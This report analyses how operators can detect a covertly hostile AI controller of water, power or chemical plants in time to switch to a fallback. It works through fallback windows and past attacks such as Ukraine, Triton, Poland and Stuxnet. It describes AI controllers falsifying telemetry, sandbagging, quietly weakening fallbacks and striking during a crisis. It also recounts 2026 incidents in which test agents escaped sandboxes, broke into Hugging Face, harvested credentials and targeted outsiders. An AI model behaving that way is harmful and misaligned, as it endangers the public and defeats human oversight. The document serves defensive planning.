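# Detecting a covertly hostile AI infrastructure controller in time to switch to a fallback

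## What a hostile infrastructure controller is and what could replace it

Power grids, waterworks and chemical plants depend on control systems, which read measurements from a physical process and issue the commands that steer it. Engineers call this hardware and software operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from office computing. For decades the software followed rules that engineers had written in advance, but in the past ten years a few operators have begun to let AI systems issue some of the commands. An AI system that does this is a controller of the process. A hostile controller is one that works against its operators' aims while trying to appear normal.

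A site with an AI controller can usually run without it, at least for a while. Older control software, simple automatic devices beside the machinery, or people with their hands on the valves can take over. Any of these is a fallback, and passing authority to it is a switchover. But the fallback uses the same pumps, tanks, wires and staff that the hostile controller has been working on, so the controller can spoil it without ever attacking it directly. A replacement therefore protects people only if someone recognises the hostility while the replacement still works. The time from the first hostile act until the fallback can no longer take over is the fallback window, and a scheme succeeds only if

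time to notice + time to decide + time to switch < fallback window.

There is no known publicly documented case of an AI controller covertly sabotaging infrastructure. The available evidence is indirect and concerns human attackers, ordinary faults, and AI agents in other settings.

### A control loop, with a water tank

A town might draw its water from one tank with a floor area of 500 square metres and walls 6 metres high. The town uses 300 cubic metres an hour on average, and a pump can supply up to 600. The control loop has four parts. The process is the water rising and falling in the tank. The sensors that measure it are a level gauge and flow meters on the inlet and outlet. A control device compares the measured level with a target, say 4 metres. The pump is the actuator, the part that changes something physical.

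The level changes each hour by (inflow − outflow) / 500 metres. A conventional rule for holding it steady might be

inflow = 300 + 200 × (4 − measured level).

If the gauge reads 3.5 metres, the pump delivers 400 cubic metres an hour and the level starts to rise by 20 centimetres an hour, slowing as it nears the 4-metre target. But the rule uses the measured level, so if the gauge reads half a metre too high, the loop settles with 3.5 metres of water in the tank while the screen shows 4 metres.

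The tank also gives the town time to respond. If the pump stops when the water level is at 4 metres, the town has 2,000 cubic metres left, enough for 6 hours and 40 minutes of average use. If the pump instead sticks at full speed, the tank overflows after 3 hours and 20 minutes.

Real systems have several layers of control loops. A local controller at the pump station, a small rugged computer, runs a rule like the one above. Above it is a supervisory layer of control-room computers that collect telemetry (measurements and equipment states from the field), show it to operators, and choose the targets for many pumps and tanks at once. An AI system can work in either layer, and *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partner agencies, sorts AI uses by the same layers. In the example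 town, the AI controller is supervisory. It picks the target level and the pumping hours, can command the pump directly, and handles the telemetry before it reaches the operators' screen.

A safety instrumented system is a separate automatic system that brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. At the tank, it could be a float switch at 5.5 metres, wired directly to the pump's power supply, that cuts the pump off regardless of what any computer commands. The switch will prevent a flood, but it does nothing about a tank that stays at 2 metres for a whole fire season, or a pump that starts and stops so often that its motor burns out, because neither crosses the switch's limit. Detection is therefore still needed even where hard limits are in place.

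### How far AI controls physical processes today

Switching away from an AI system that only advises takes almost no effort, because a person reads each recommendation and can decline to carry it out. If the system issues commands instead, its output reaches the equipment unless something blocks it.

Most AI on power grids still advises human operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations for its staff. At TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, a tool named GridOptions proposes ways to relieve overloaded lines. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) found that communication runs only from the tool to the operators, who make the decisions. In April 2026, the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented a control-room assistant that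 does not actively intervene in grid operations (VDE, 2026). Verdantix's *Market Insight* reports the same pattern across utilities, which have adopted AI quickly for forecasting and planning but made little use of it for real-time autonomous control.

Direct control is rarer, and the best-described early case comes from data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google let an AI system apply cooling settings itself in 2018, after using one to recommend them since 2016. Every five minutes, the AI takes in readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how possible actions would change energy use, discards those with low confidence, and sends the best remaining set to the site. A local control system checks the commands against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators can leave AI mode at any time,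 which returns the site to its ordinary rules. Energy savings grew from 12 to about 30 percent in nine months. Operators had pushed for autonomy because carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort.

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI system has controlled two valves on a distillation column since 2022. It learned on a simulator of the plant through reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a reward). The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it after a 35-day run and nearly a year of field testing. Yokogawa (2023), the vendor, calls this a world first for direct plant control by such a system and reports that it uses 40 percent less steam than manual control. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents together control the removal of acid gases. The company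 connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. It reports early reductions of 10 to 15 percent in the use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases), but a detailed evaluation is still under way.

The clearest grid case is Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator. A grid must match generation to consumption at every moment to hold its frequency at 50 hertz, and Swissgrid buys "control energy" to cover any mismatch. Between January and May 2025 it turned a decision-support tool into an autopilot that chooses and activates offers of this energy. According to Steiner's company account, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, human operators keep an overview and regularly check the results. They had been sceptical, and hardly used the advisory version until the company brought in interns to help operate it.

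Two announcements from 2026 are less clear about whether the AI acts without human approval. DEWA's *Gas Turbine Intelligent Controller boosts power generation by 29 MW* (2026) claims "real-time, autonomous control" of gas turbines and reports added capacity in 14 units at Dubai's Jebel Ali power and desalination complex, but a DEWA executive describes the same system as an aid to monitoring and faster decisions. In July, a hydropower company in Sichuan launched an AI operating model for a 10-gigawatt base of hydro, wind and solar plants. People's Daily's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) lists dispatch among the model's tasks but does not specify whether a person approves each order.

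Nearly all of these accounts come from the vendor or the operator, so they are better evidence that direct control happens than that it works as well as claimed. Google, ENEOS and Swissgrid all began with a system whose suggestions people carried out, and gave it more authority once staff were used to it. A Google vice president told MIT Technology Review (*Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018) that managers had few concerns about the handover because they trusted the earlier system. That trust is reasonable if the tool has no aims beyond its task, but if a controller behaves well *because* people are checking each command, a clean record as an adviser would predict little about how it behaves once it has direct control.

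Most AI controllers in service are narrow. Software that has learned to control the liquid level in a column with two valves has no obvious way to model its operators or plan a deception. If such a system turns hostile, the more likely cause is an outsider tampering with it. Controllers that turn covertly hostile on their own become a practical concern as operators give these jobs to more general AI systems.

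### What can take over

Fallbacks differ most in what has to be intact before they can run. The table sets them out for the tank.

| Fallback | At the tank | Staff | Sensors | Communications | Power and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional control software | A control-room program sets level targets from a fixed daily schedule | A normal shift | Every reading the program uses | Working links to each site | Power at both ends; a clean copy of the program and its settings |
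| Local automatic control | The pump-station computer holds 4 metres by the simple rule | Someone to set the target and visit now and then | The tank's own level gauge | None while the target stays fixed | Power on site; unaltered local logic |
| Manual operation | A worker reads a gauge on the tank wall and switches the pump | Trained people at every site, day and night | A gauge that a person can read on the spot | Telephone or radio | Power for the pump; no software if the pump has a hand switch |
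| Safe shutdown | The pump stops and the inlet valve closes | Few to stop, more to restart | Enough to confirm that the process has come to rest | None if it is automatic | Little power; intact safety logic |

From the first row to the third, the fallback relies less on computers and more on people. A town with one tank can send someone to the pump station. A company with four hundred tanks can't do the same unless it has kept that many people on call and in practice, since manual skill fades with disuse. Unlike the other fallbacks, shutdown varies in value depending on what the process is for. A chemical plant can stop, lose some product and start again the next week. If the pump at the town's tank stops, the town has under seven hours of water. For a regional power grid, a shutdown is the disaster the operators want to avoid.

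The stated fallback may also differ from the one staff would really use. A member of the production team at Yokkaichi says in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that if things went wrong, they could simply stop the AI and return to normal operation under the plant's control system. But that system had never managed those two valves well enough, so the real fallback at this column is experienced operators working them by hand. They did this before the AI was introduced, and relieving them of the frequent interventions was one reason to bring it in.

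Switching to the fallback can also reduce capacity. DEWA credits its controller with about 29 extra megawatts across the 14 turbines, and counts the generating plant it does not need to build as a saving. If planners come to rely on those megawatts, a switchover may remove them, possibly on the hottest day of the year. The amount is small, but the same loss would occur wherever an AI controller lets a system run closer to its limits than the fallback can.

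### Four ways hostility may show

Overt failure is the easiest kind to detect. The pump runs at full speed past 4 metres, the high-level alarm sounds, and after two and a half hours the float switch cuts the power. Operators don't need a sophisticated detector to notice this, but they may need to respond quickly. A controller trying to look normal would have little reason to fail this openly unless it could pass the event off as a crash or the fallback was already gone.

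Plausible degradation is worsening service or equipment condition that ordinary faults, wear or bad luck could also explain. Suppose a pump that used to start eight times a day now starts fourteen times, and the tank is often at 3.2 metres when the morning peak begins. Cheap electricity at odd hours or an inaccurate demand forecast could explain these changes, and each explanation may well be true. Researchers at RAND ran thousands of simulations of a power grid in which nothing was hostile. The grid's performance still began to slip as more of its operators gained AI capabilities, because those without AI struggled to respond to unexpected moves.

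With falsified telemetry, the screen can show a steady 4 metres while the tank drains. Alarms that depend on the level reading do not go off, and operators who trust the screen do not report a problem. Local control still works if the false value enters between the pump station and the screen, where it misleads only the operators. If the false value enters at the gauge, the local rule at the station also acts on it, so switching to local control does not help.

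Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, in a test or in operation. A controller that could keep the tank within 10 centimetres of its target might keep it only within 40, and operators who had never seen better would consider that normal. In an acceptance test, it might hide its ability to predict what the gauges should read, so that its owners conclude it could not forge the readings. Sandbagging is hard to detect when nobody knows the best achievable performance, which is why some tests try to draw out hidden ability. At Yokkaichi, the AI holds the column within 5 percent of its target level and staff hope for 2 percent, but they do not know the best achievable figure. There is no sign of sandbagging there.

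A capable hostile controller could combine these, for instance by wearing out a pump slowly while it reports healthy vibration readings.

### Misaligned or subverted

A controller can become hostile in two ways. Training may leave it misaligned, with goals that differ from those of its operators, or an outsider may subvert it by altering the model, its instructions or the data it learns from. In a related attack, an adversary deceives the AI system without altering it. *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, an HSToday article by Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University, describes a hypothetical case in which an adversary feeds false sensor data to an AI that manages energy. The AI, working as intended, then misallocates power on a hot day and causes rolling blackouts.

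These causes look alike to the operator at the tank. The level is wrong or the pump is behaving oddly, and the commands come from the same place. Telling the causes apart means examining logs, model files and network traffic, which can take days or weeks, but the operator has only a few hours. Asking the controller for its reasons helps little because a hostile one can lie, and RAND warns that there may be no way to understand an AI system's reasoning even when it has only made a mistake. In each case the first useful step is to take away the controller's power to issue commands, which does not require a diagnosis. The first decision, whether to switch, is therefore often the same.

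The cause does affect which fallback to choose. An intruder who reached the AI system through the control-room network may also have reached the conventional software on that network, which favours local or manual control. Forged sensor data will mislead any fallback that reads the same sensors. If the model itself is misaligned, even a clean installation of it is not a suitable replacement, but after a simple intrusion a verified copy might return to service once the intruder is out. An operator who does not yet know the cause does best to choose the fallback that shares the least with the controller, provided that it can handle the workload.

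## Estimating how long the fallback will remain usable

An operator who picks the fallback that shares least with the controller still needs to know how long it will remain usable. Without at least a rough estimate of this fallback window, the operator can't tell whether an alarm that takes six hours would come in time. The operator also needs to know how soon the process could suffer damage that no fallback can undo. For example, if a town's only pump seizes, the town has no water even if local control still works.

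The response therefore has to beat a second deadline as well as the fallback window:

time to notice + time to decide + time to switch < the shorter of the fallback window and the time to irreversible damage

Both deadlines are measured from the first hostile act, which can come well before anything looks wrong. The switching time ends only when someone has confirmed that the fallback is in charge. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military AI, gives a hypothetical example of what can happen without that confirmation. An operator suspends an AI system's authority and the screen shows that the order was received, but a software agent acting for the system keeps issuing changes through another service.

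### Putting numbers on the window

One way to estimate how long a fallback will remain usable is to list everything it needs and work out how quickly the controller could make each item unusable with the access it has. The estimate is the shortest of those times, and it will differ between fallbacks, even at the same site.

The conventional control program for the town's water tank can serve as a fallback only if a clean copy of its settings exists. If the AI controller can write to the machine that stores the settings, the fallback may remain usable for only a few seconds. If the town instead makes daily backups, keeps each one for 30 days and stores them where the controller cannot reach, backups of altered settings will gradually replace the clean ones. The last clean copy will be deleted 30 days after it was made. Operators lose the skill needed for manual operation over months or years.

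The time available to switch over also depends on the state of the process. If the controller has kept the tank at 2 metres for the past month instead of 4, a stopped pump leaves the town only 3 hours and 20 minutes of water. The controller has then halved the time available without crossing any alarm limit. A window calculated at installation may therefore be badly out of date, and the estimate should assume the worst condition in which the controller could plausibly leave the process.

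The controller can also shorten the time a fallback remains usable by gaining access to more systems. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Each new password or network link the controller acquires may therefore make a fallback unusable.

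For example, a pump station's control computer might draw its power through a battery. A hostile controller switches off the charger but reports the battery as full. The computer will lose power in 24 hours, and operators will then be unable to control the station locally. If they take 23 hours to notice the problem, 2 hours to decide whether to switch and 4 hours to switch, they need 29 hours in total, 5 more than they have.

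Saving an hour helps equally at any stage, but only detection takes long enough to be shortened by many hours. The total would still be 27 hours if the managers decided instantly, or 25 if the switch took no time, both too long. If detection still took 23 hours, the operators would have to decide and switch in less than an hour altogether. Cutting detection to 17 hours would be enough without changing the other stages, and would leave an hour to spare.

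Where a site should spend its money depends on how long each step takes. A site that notices within 1 hour, decides in 2 and needs 24 to get crews into place should spend it on crews. Lengthening the window can also be cheaper than speeding up the response. A second battery that doubled the window to 48 hours would let the original 29-hour response succeed with 19 hours to spare.

The damage deadline can be the earlier of the two. Suppose the controller is also running the pump with too little oil, so that its bearings will seize after 20 hours. A response that takes 23 hours in total still saves local control, but by then the pump is wrecked. To save the pump as well, the operators have to notice within 14 hours.

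These examples treat each delay as fixed, but real delays vary. Eurasia Review argues that an average response time should never hide occasional delays that exceed a critical deadline. Suppose operators notice hostile acts after 4 hours nine times out of ten, but take 64 hours the tenth time because it falls over a long weekend. The average is 10 hours. Adding 6 hours to decide and switch gives 16, which is within a 24-hour window, but one time in ten the total is 70 hours and the scheme fails. A hostile controller that can choose when to act will choose the long weekend, so the slow case is the better one to plan for.

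### Attacks that also disabled the fallback

Humans have targeted fallbacks in several infrastructure attacks. Each case below gives some idea of what a fallback can survive and how long the intruders went unnoticed.

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at substations across Ukraine. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, reported in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) that they hit three regional distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also attacked the means of recovery by wiping computers, corrupting the devices that connected substations to the control rooms, and scheduling some servers' backup power supplies to disconnect. A flood of telephone calls made it harder for customers to report outages.

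Operators knew at once that something was wrong because they could see breakers opening on their screens, but the intruders had already been in the companies' networks for months. Manual operation still worked as a fallback. Crews travelled to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. Remote control took much longer to recover, and the companies were still operating under constraints when ICS-CERT published its alert two months later. If their only fallback had been conventional control software, the same attack would have disabled it too.

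The next attack came shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, when malware opened breakers at a transmission substation north of Kyiv. Part of the city lost power for a little over an hour, until staff restored it by hand. Joe Slowik of the industrial security company Dragos later argued in *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2019) that the blackout was meant to be only the first step. The malware then wiped control computers, which left operators unable to monitor the system, and tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when a dangerous current flows. If that had worked, staff hurrying to restore power would have reconnected unprotected equipment.

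An error in the malware stopped it from disabling the relays. Slowik inferred the attackers' intention from the code and the sequence of events, and nobody has confirmed it. If he is right, the plan depended on the operators switching to manual control quickly. A fast switchover helps only if the fallback is in the condition the operators think it is in.

In 2017, attackers reached a safety instrumented system at a refinery and petrochemical site in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, Triton, could change the logic of the controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The plant shut down unexpectedly in June. According to Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the investigation, the people who examined the equipment then did not recognise an attack, and the plant restarted. Investigators found the malware after another shutdown on 4 August. *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"*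 (FireEye, 2017) traces the August shutdown to a failed check between redundant processors in the safety controllers, which put the controllers into a safe state.

The site lost production and ran for about two months with a safety system its owners had no good reason to trust. The controllers' internal check still worked, but a mistake by the attackers set it off. Without that mistake, the plant would have kept running and the safety system would have appeared normal until someone needed it.

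The most detailed recent case is from Poland, where attackers struck energy sites on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. CERT Polska, the national computer-emergency team, reports in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that at least 30 wind and solar farms lost communication with local grid operators after the attackers damaged the devices used for remote control. The attackers also disabled protection relays in two cases and changed settings on communication equipment in a way that would delay repairs.

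The wind turbines and solar panels kept generating. The farms had in effect switched to local automatic control without anyone choosing it. The national grid operator saw no effect on grid stability, and analyses suggested that even losing all 30 sites would not have threatened it at the time. This is encouraging for local control as a fallback, although sites without working protection relays would have been less safe during a short circuit.

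On the same day, attackers tried to wipe computers at a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. Security software on the machines detected and blocked the malware, but the detection came late. The first suspicious activity at the plant dated from between March and May, and the software had flagged a probable password theft months before the attack. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same intruders were responsible for the earlier activity.

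At a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the attack did reach the machinery. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reconstructs the timing:

| Date and time | Event at the smaller plant |
|---|---|
| 18 to 25 December | Intruders explore the plant's network |
| 29 December, about 5:30 a.m. | Their activity on the day of the attack begins |
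| About 7:00 a.m. | The attack hits the plant's control systems |
| About 7:30 a.m. | Staff start recovery |
| About 10:10 a.m. | The intruders' activity ends |

The intruders stopped several industrial controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups, so the outage was short and customers kept their heat and electricity. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, which made the investigation harder.

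The response took 11 days measured from the intruders' arrival in the plant's network, though it looks quick measured from 7:00, when the plant's control systems came under attack. The recovery also began while the intruders were still inside the network. For more than two and a half hours, they might have been able to stop the restored controllers again, though there is no sign that they tried. If a hostile AI controller were in their place, staff would have to assume that it would try, and isolate it before restoring anything.

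Staff at the plant did not know they were under attack. Maintenance was under way, so they assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew about the other incidents that day. The plant still recovered in time because reloading a clean program was the right response whether the cause was a mistake or an attack. The fallback remained usable because staff had working backups and could still access the equipment.

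In all of these cases something conventional or manual survived, which is some reason for optimism about fallbacks. But the attackers were outsiders who had to learn the systems they attacked. An AI controller that has run a site for three years already has legitimate access to much of the equipment and would probably know where the weak points are.

### How quickly people noticed AI agents in 2026

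Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provide figures on AI systems that acted outside their permissions. In both, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, were trying to solve tests of hacking ability. Nobody had put them in charge of a physical process.

In the first incident, agents at OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find material that would help them pass the test. In the second, agents under test at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used the internet access that testers had given them to target real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to support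 it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

News coverage may leave the impression that OpenAI took over a week and AISI took an hour. Those two figures measure different things, because AISI's hour starts at the alert. The organisations' own reports allow a fairer comparison:

| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act against outsiders | 11 to 13 July at Hugging Face | 25 to 28 July |
| Alert that led to the stop | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Morning of 28 July |
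| Test runs stopped | From 17:37 UTC the same day | Within an hour of the alert |
| First of these acts to the stop | About 8 days | About 3 days |

AISI responded very quickly once it had an alert, and almost all of its delay came from not noticing the problem sooner. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it says that general security monitoring caught the unusual data transfers after the fact. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), shows the most serious case spanning 34.5 hours. That is longer than the illustrative 24-hour window, so even an instant response to the alert would have come too late.

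OpenAI's delay is harder to measure because the 19 July alert was not the first. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected something scanning the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and found that agents were using an internal software store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the store crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and early the next day agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt store.

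Detection was fairly quick in June, and most of the time after that was spent deciding what to do. The first shutdowns came on 19 July, 22 days after the 27 June alert. A faster alarm would not have helped much unless it had also led someone to act. OpenAI says that its newer monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, though this is a judgement made with hindsight. The company is also working on a mechanism that ends a test automatically if the people it alerts do not respond in time, which addresses the decision delay more directly.

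In the five and a half hours between the 19 July alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, gained deep control of one of the machines, and created an administrator account. If the agents had been trying to disable the company's monitoring, the company might have lost it while still investigating. Stopping the agents completely took longer. OpenAI reported that the workloads of that model family were shut down by 23 July, then found and stopped another version on 29 July. An operator who measures switching time only up to the first shutdown command will therefore underestimate it.

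Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its own anomaly detection flagged the intrusion, which spread over a weekend. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. But by OpenAI's account, the agents had needed less than 13 hours to go from running code on a single machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

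It is unclear how well these times apply to infrastructure. A power grid has physical measurements that can expose trouble quickly and a control room staffed day and night, whereas neither research organisation had monitoring built for the behaviour it encountered. But a hostile controller would try to look normal from the start, while OpenAI found little evidence that its agents tried to thwart human reviewers. Removing the controller of a regional grid is also far more disruptive than stopping a test, so managers there would probably hesitate for longer. An operator who has not measured how long detection takes on their own system should assume it takes days until a realistic exercise shows otherwise. The town's tank, with less than seven hours of water, would be empty by then.

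### Gradual erosion and the sudden strike

The time available also depends on whether a controller does its damage slowly or all at once. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a version of each in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019).

In the slow version of AI catastrophe that Christiano describes, nobody needs to be hostile. AI systems become very good at improving whatever people can measure, the measurements diverge from what people want, and society gradually loses the ability to correct course. In his sudden version, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well because good behaviour gains them more of it. They might do so until a period of stress, such as a war or a natural disaster, when many automated systems fail together and people cannot recover. Christiano expects the catastrophe to begin in such a period partly because that would be the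 first moment when recovery was impossible. By then, an infrastructure operator could no longer switch to a working fallback.

A hostile controller could follow either pattern. Gradual sabotage leaves some evidence in the service, such as the extra pump starts at the town's tank. Each week the operators wait gives them more data but leaves the fallback in worse condition. The operators can calculate how long an alarm needs to detect such a drift, and that delay has to fit inside the window along with the other delays.

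The fallback can also erode without any hostile act. Hindustan Times lists weakening human monitoring as one way people can gradually lose control of an AI system. After two good years with an AI controller, for example, a water company may decide that it no longer needs all its night crews. Each cut is reasonable on its own, but the cuts shorten the fallback window, as sabotage would.

A controller that behaves perfectly until it attacks may leave no earlier evidence in how the service runs. In that case, better statistics on pump starts and tank levels will not help, because they will contain nothing unusual. Operators can respond only once the attack begins, and if the controller runs many sites, they will run short of staff before information.

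Suppose a company has 400 tanks like the town's, each holding 6 hours and 40 minutes of water, and the controller stops every pump at once. The company has 20 crews, and a crew needs 45 minutes to drive to a site and put its pump under local control. Even if the company notices and decides instantly, each crew can restore only 8 sites before the tanks run dry, which saves 160 towns and leaves 240 without water. To save them all, the company would need 50 crews, or pump stations that return to local control automatically when they lose contact with the control room. The attacks in Ukraine and Poland hit several companies or dozens of sites on a single day, so planning for one failed site at a time is not enough.

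The service may show no sign of trouble before an attack, so operators have to monitor the fallback itself. A controller that plans to attack has a reason to weaken the fallback first, and this may leave traces even while the water level is perfect. For example, a backup may fail to load, or the settings at a pump station may no longer match the approved copy. Operators should also track ordinary limits on readiness, such as how many trained people could reach a site tonight. If any of these gets worse, operators should shorten their estimate of how long the fallback will remain usable, whatever the cause.

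Checking every station every month may be too expensive, but a random sample can reveal widespread tampering. If a controller has disabled local control at 40 of the 400 stations, a test of 20 stations chosen at random has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. This assumes that the test would expose the fault and that the controller cannot learn which stations will be tested in time to repair them first. A sample this size is much less likely to catch tampering at only two or three stations, so the most important stations need a check every time.

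## Telling sabotage from ordinary faults and wear

Suppose a random test finds that local control no longer works at one of a company's 400 pump stations, and a technician finds a setting that differs from the approved copy. A hostile controller could have changed it, but a contractor could also have changed it by mistake. The station needs repair either way. Whether the company should also start to distrust its controller depends on how often such faults occur without sabotage, and on whether this one has features that accidental faults usually lack.

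### Why slow damage is harder to recognise

With an overt failure, operators at least know that something is wrong and will start to respond, though they may get the cause wrong. Staff at the smaller Polish heating plant, for example, mistakenly blamed a contractor's engineers.

Operators may never respond to degradation that has a plausible innocent explanation. Suppose a town's water pump now starts fourteen times a day instead of eight. The controller could be running it when electricity is cheap, a worn valve could be letting water run back, a gauge could be giving unsteady readings, or a new housing estate could be using more water. Usually one of these is the true cause.

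The explanation for the extra starts may also come from the controller itself. It might tell a manager that electricity was cheap at 2 a.m. and again at 4 a.m. The manager can confirm those prices with the electricity company, but the controller may still have started the pump for another reason. Working out the cheapest schedule independently is more useful. If that schedule needs nine starts a day, the tariff explains only one of the six extra starts.

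### Stuxnet's broken centrifuges

The best-documented sabotage made to look like equipment trouble took place at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Natanz used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate one form of uranium from another. The saboteurs used Stuxnet, malware that involved no AI. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially acknowledged it.

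Stuxnet altered the industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges. An early version, in circulation by 2007, closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. A 2009 version changed their speed instead. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec reconstructed the timing of the 2009 version in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). After about two weeks of normal running, it drove the centrifuges too fast for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes, then returned them to normal speed. These changes were so brief and far apart that anyone who checked at a random moment would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

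The operators saw centrifuges breaking, but their screens showed normal operation because the early version of Stuxnet was replaying readings it had recorded before the attack. The centrifuge's old, fragile design was a ready explanation for the breakages. According to Kim Zetter's book *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), the plant normally replaced up to a tenth of its machines each year, or about 800. International inspectors, whose cameras recorded equipment going in and out, later estimated that workers had replaced 1,000 to 2,000 machines in a few months around the end of 2009. That is far above the usual rate, but a bad batch of parts could also have caused it.

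The saboteurs seem to have wanted this confusion. David Sanger reported in the New York Times article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) that the planners hoped the Iranians would blame poor parts, poor engineering or incompetence. When a few machines failed, the Iranians shut down groups of 164 to look for sabotage. They dismissed staff and eventually posted people inside the plant to report by radio what they saw. Sanger's account relies largely on unnamed officials, who had some reason to make the operation sound clever. But Ralph Langner, a German industrial security specialist, reached a similar view from the code. He argued in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the attackers could have destroyed many machines at once but held back to avoid discovery.

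Nobody is publicly known to have identified Stuxnet from the centrifuge breakages. A small antivirus company in Belarus found it in June 2010 while examining a customer's computers in Iran that kept restarting. Researchers did not establish until November that it targeted devices that set motor speed. Later that month Iran's president said that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. By then, at least two and a half years had passed since the early version began to circulate.

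Operators facing a hostile AI controller might not get a clue like the restarting computers. Stuxnet had to spread from machine to machine to reach Natanz, and that spread led to its discovery. An AI controller would not need to spread, because it already has access to the equipment it would damage.

### Attributing the outages of November 2026

People can also make the opposite mistake and see an attack in a run of ordinary failures. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, several large American organisations lost important systems within days of each other, and many people suspected hackers or rogue AI. No public evidence supports either suspicion. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* collected the explanations that most of the organisations gave:

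| Date | What failed | Explanation from the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft email | A hidden defect that overwhelmed servers under certain loads |
| 13 November | Air traffic communications and radar links | A newly installed router that overloaded an old network |
| 16 November | Online banking at JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug |
| 17 November | Apple services | An unspecified internal update |
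| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency | Trouble during scheduled maintenance |

Workday, United Airlines and Marriott also had outages in those six days.

The air traffic failure did the most visible harm, and investigators have explained it in the most detail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, stopped all departures at 3:54 p.m. on 13 November. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*, this was 18 minutes after the trouble began. Instability had reached 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude traffic. It affected both primary and backup lines at times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). The FAA reopened the airspace at 8:15 p.m.

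Finding the cause took much longer. Within two days the FAA knew that about 1,000 connection attempts were arriving every four to five seconds, apparently from sites in Arkansas and Texas. Four days after the failure, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy still had no clear root cause. On 30 November the contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* describes the preliminary account that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress the next day. According to that account, a technician failed to install a router in Arkansas on 21 October. He returned on 13 November and eventually forced the installation through, unaware that the fibre line he was connecting had a fault. A flood of signals then spread through a backup copper line into the wider network.

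These accounts overlap but don't fully agree. The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026) reports that the router maker's parent company said its devices "did not fail". A faulty line in Arkansas doesn't by itself explain why a router in Texas also had problems, but an incompatibility might explain both. Every party had money or reputation at stake. Even though the cause was innocent and investigators could inspect everything, they took 18 days to reach a preliminary answer. The FAA kept people safe by stopping departures without waiting for that answer.

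An operator can't tell whether pump failures have risen if last year's log included only replaced pumps and this year's includes every brief stop. Published counts of the cancelled flights differ widely for the same reason. The FAA's figure for 13 November is about 12,462, including 9,082 by major airlines. Most of the rest were private flights, which is why many reports give about 9,000. Totals above 16,000 include the cancellations expected on Saturday. Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained* reports the FAA's caution that the ground stop did not cause all of the 12,462 cancellations.

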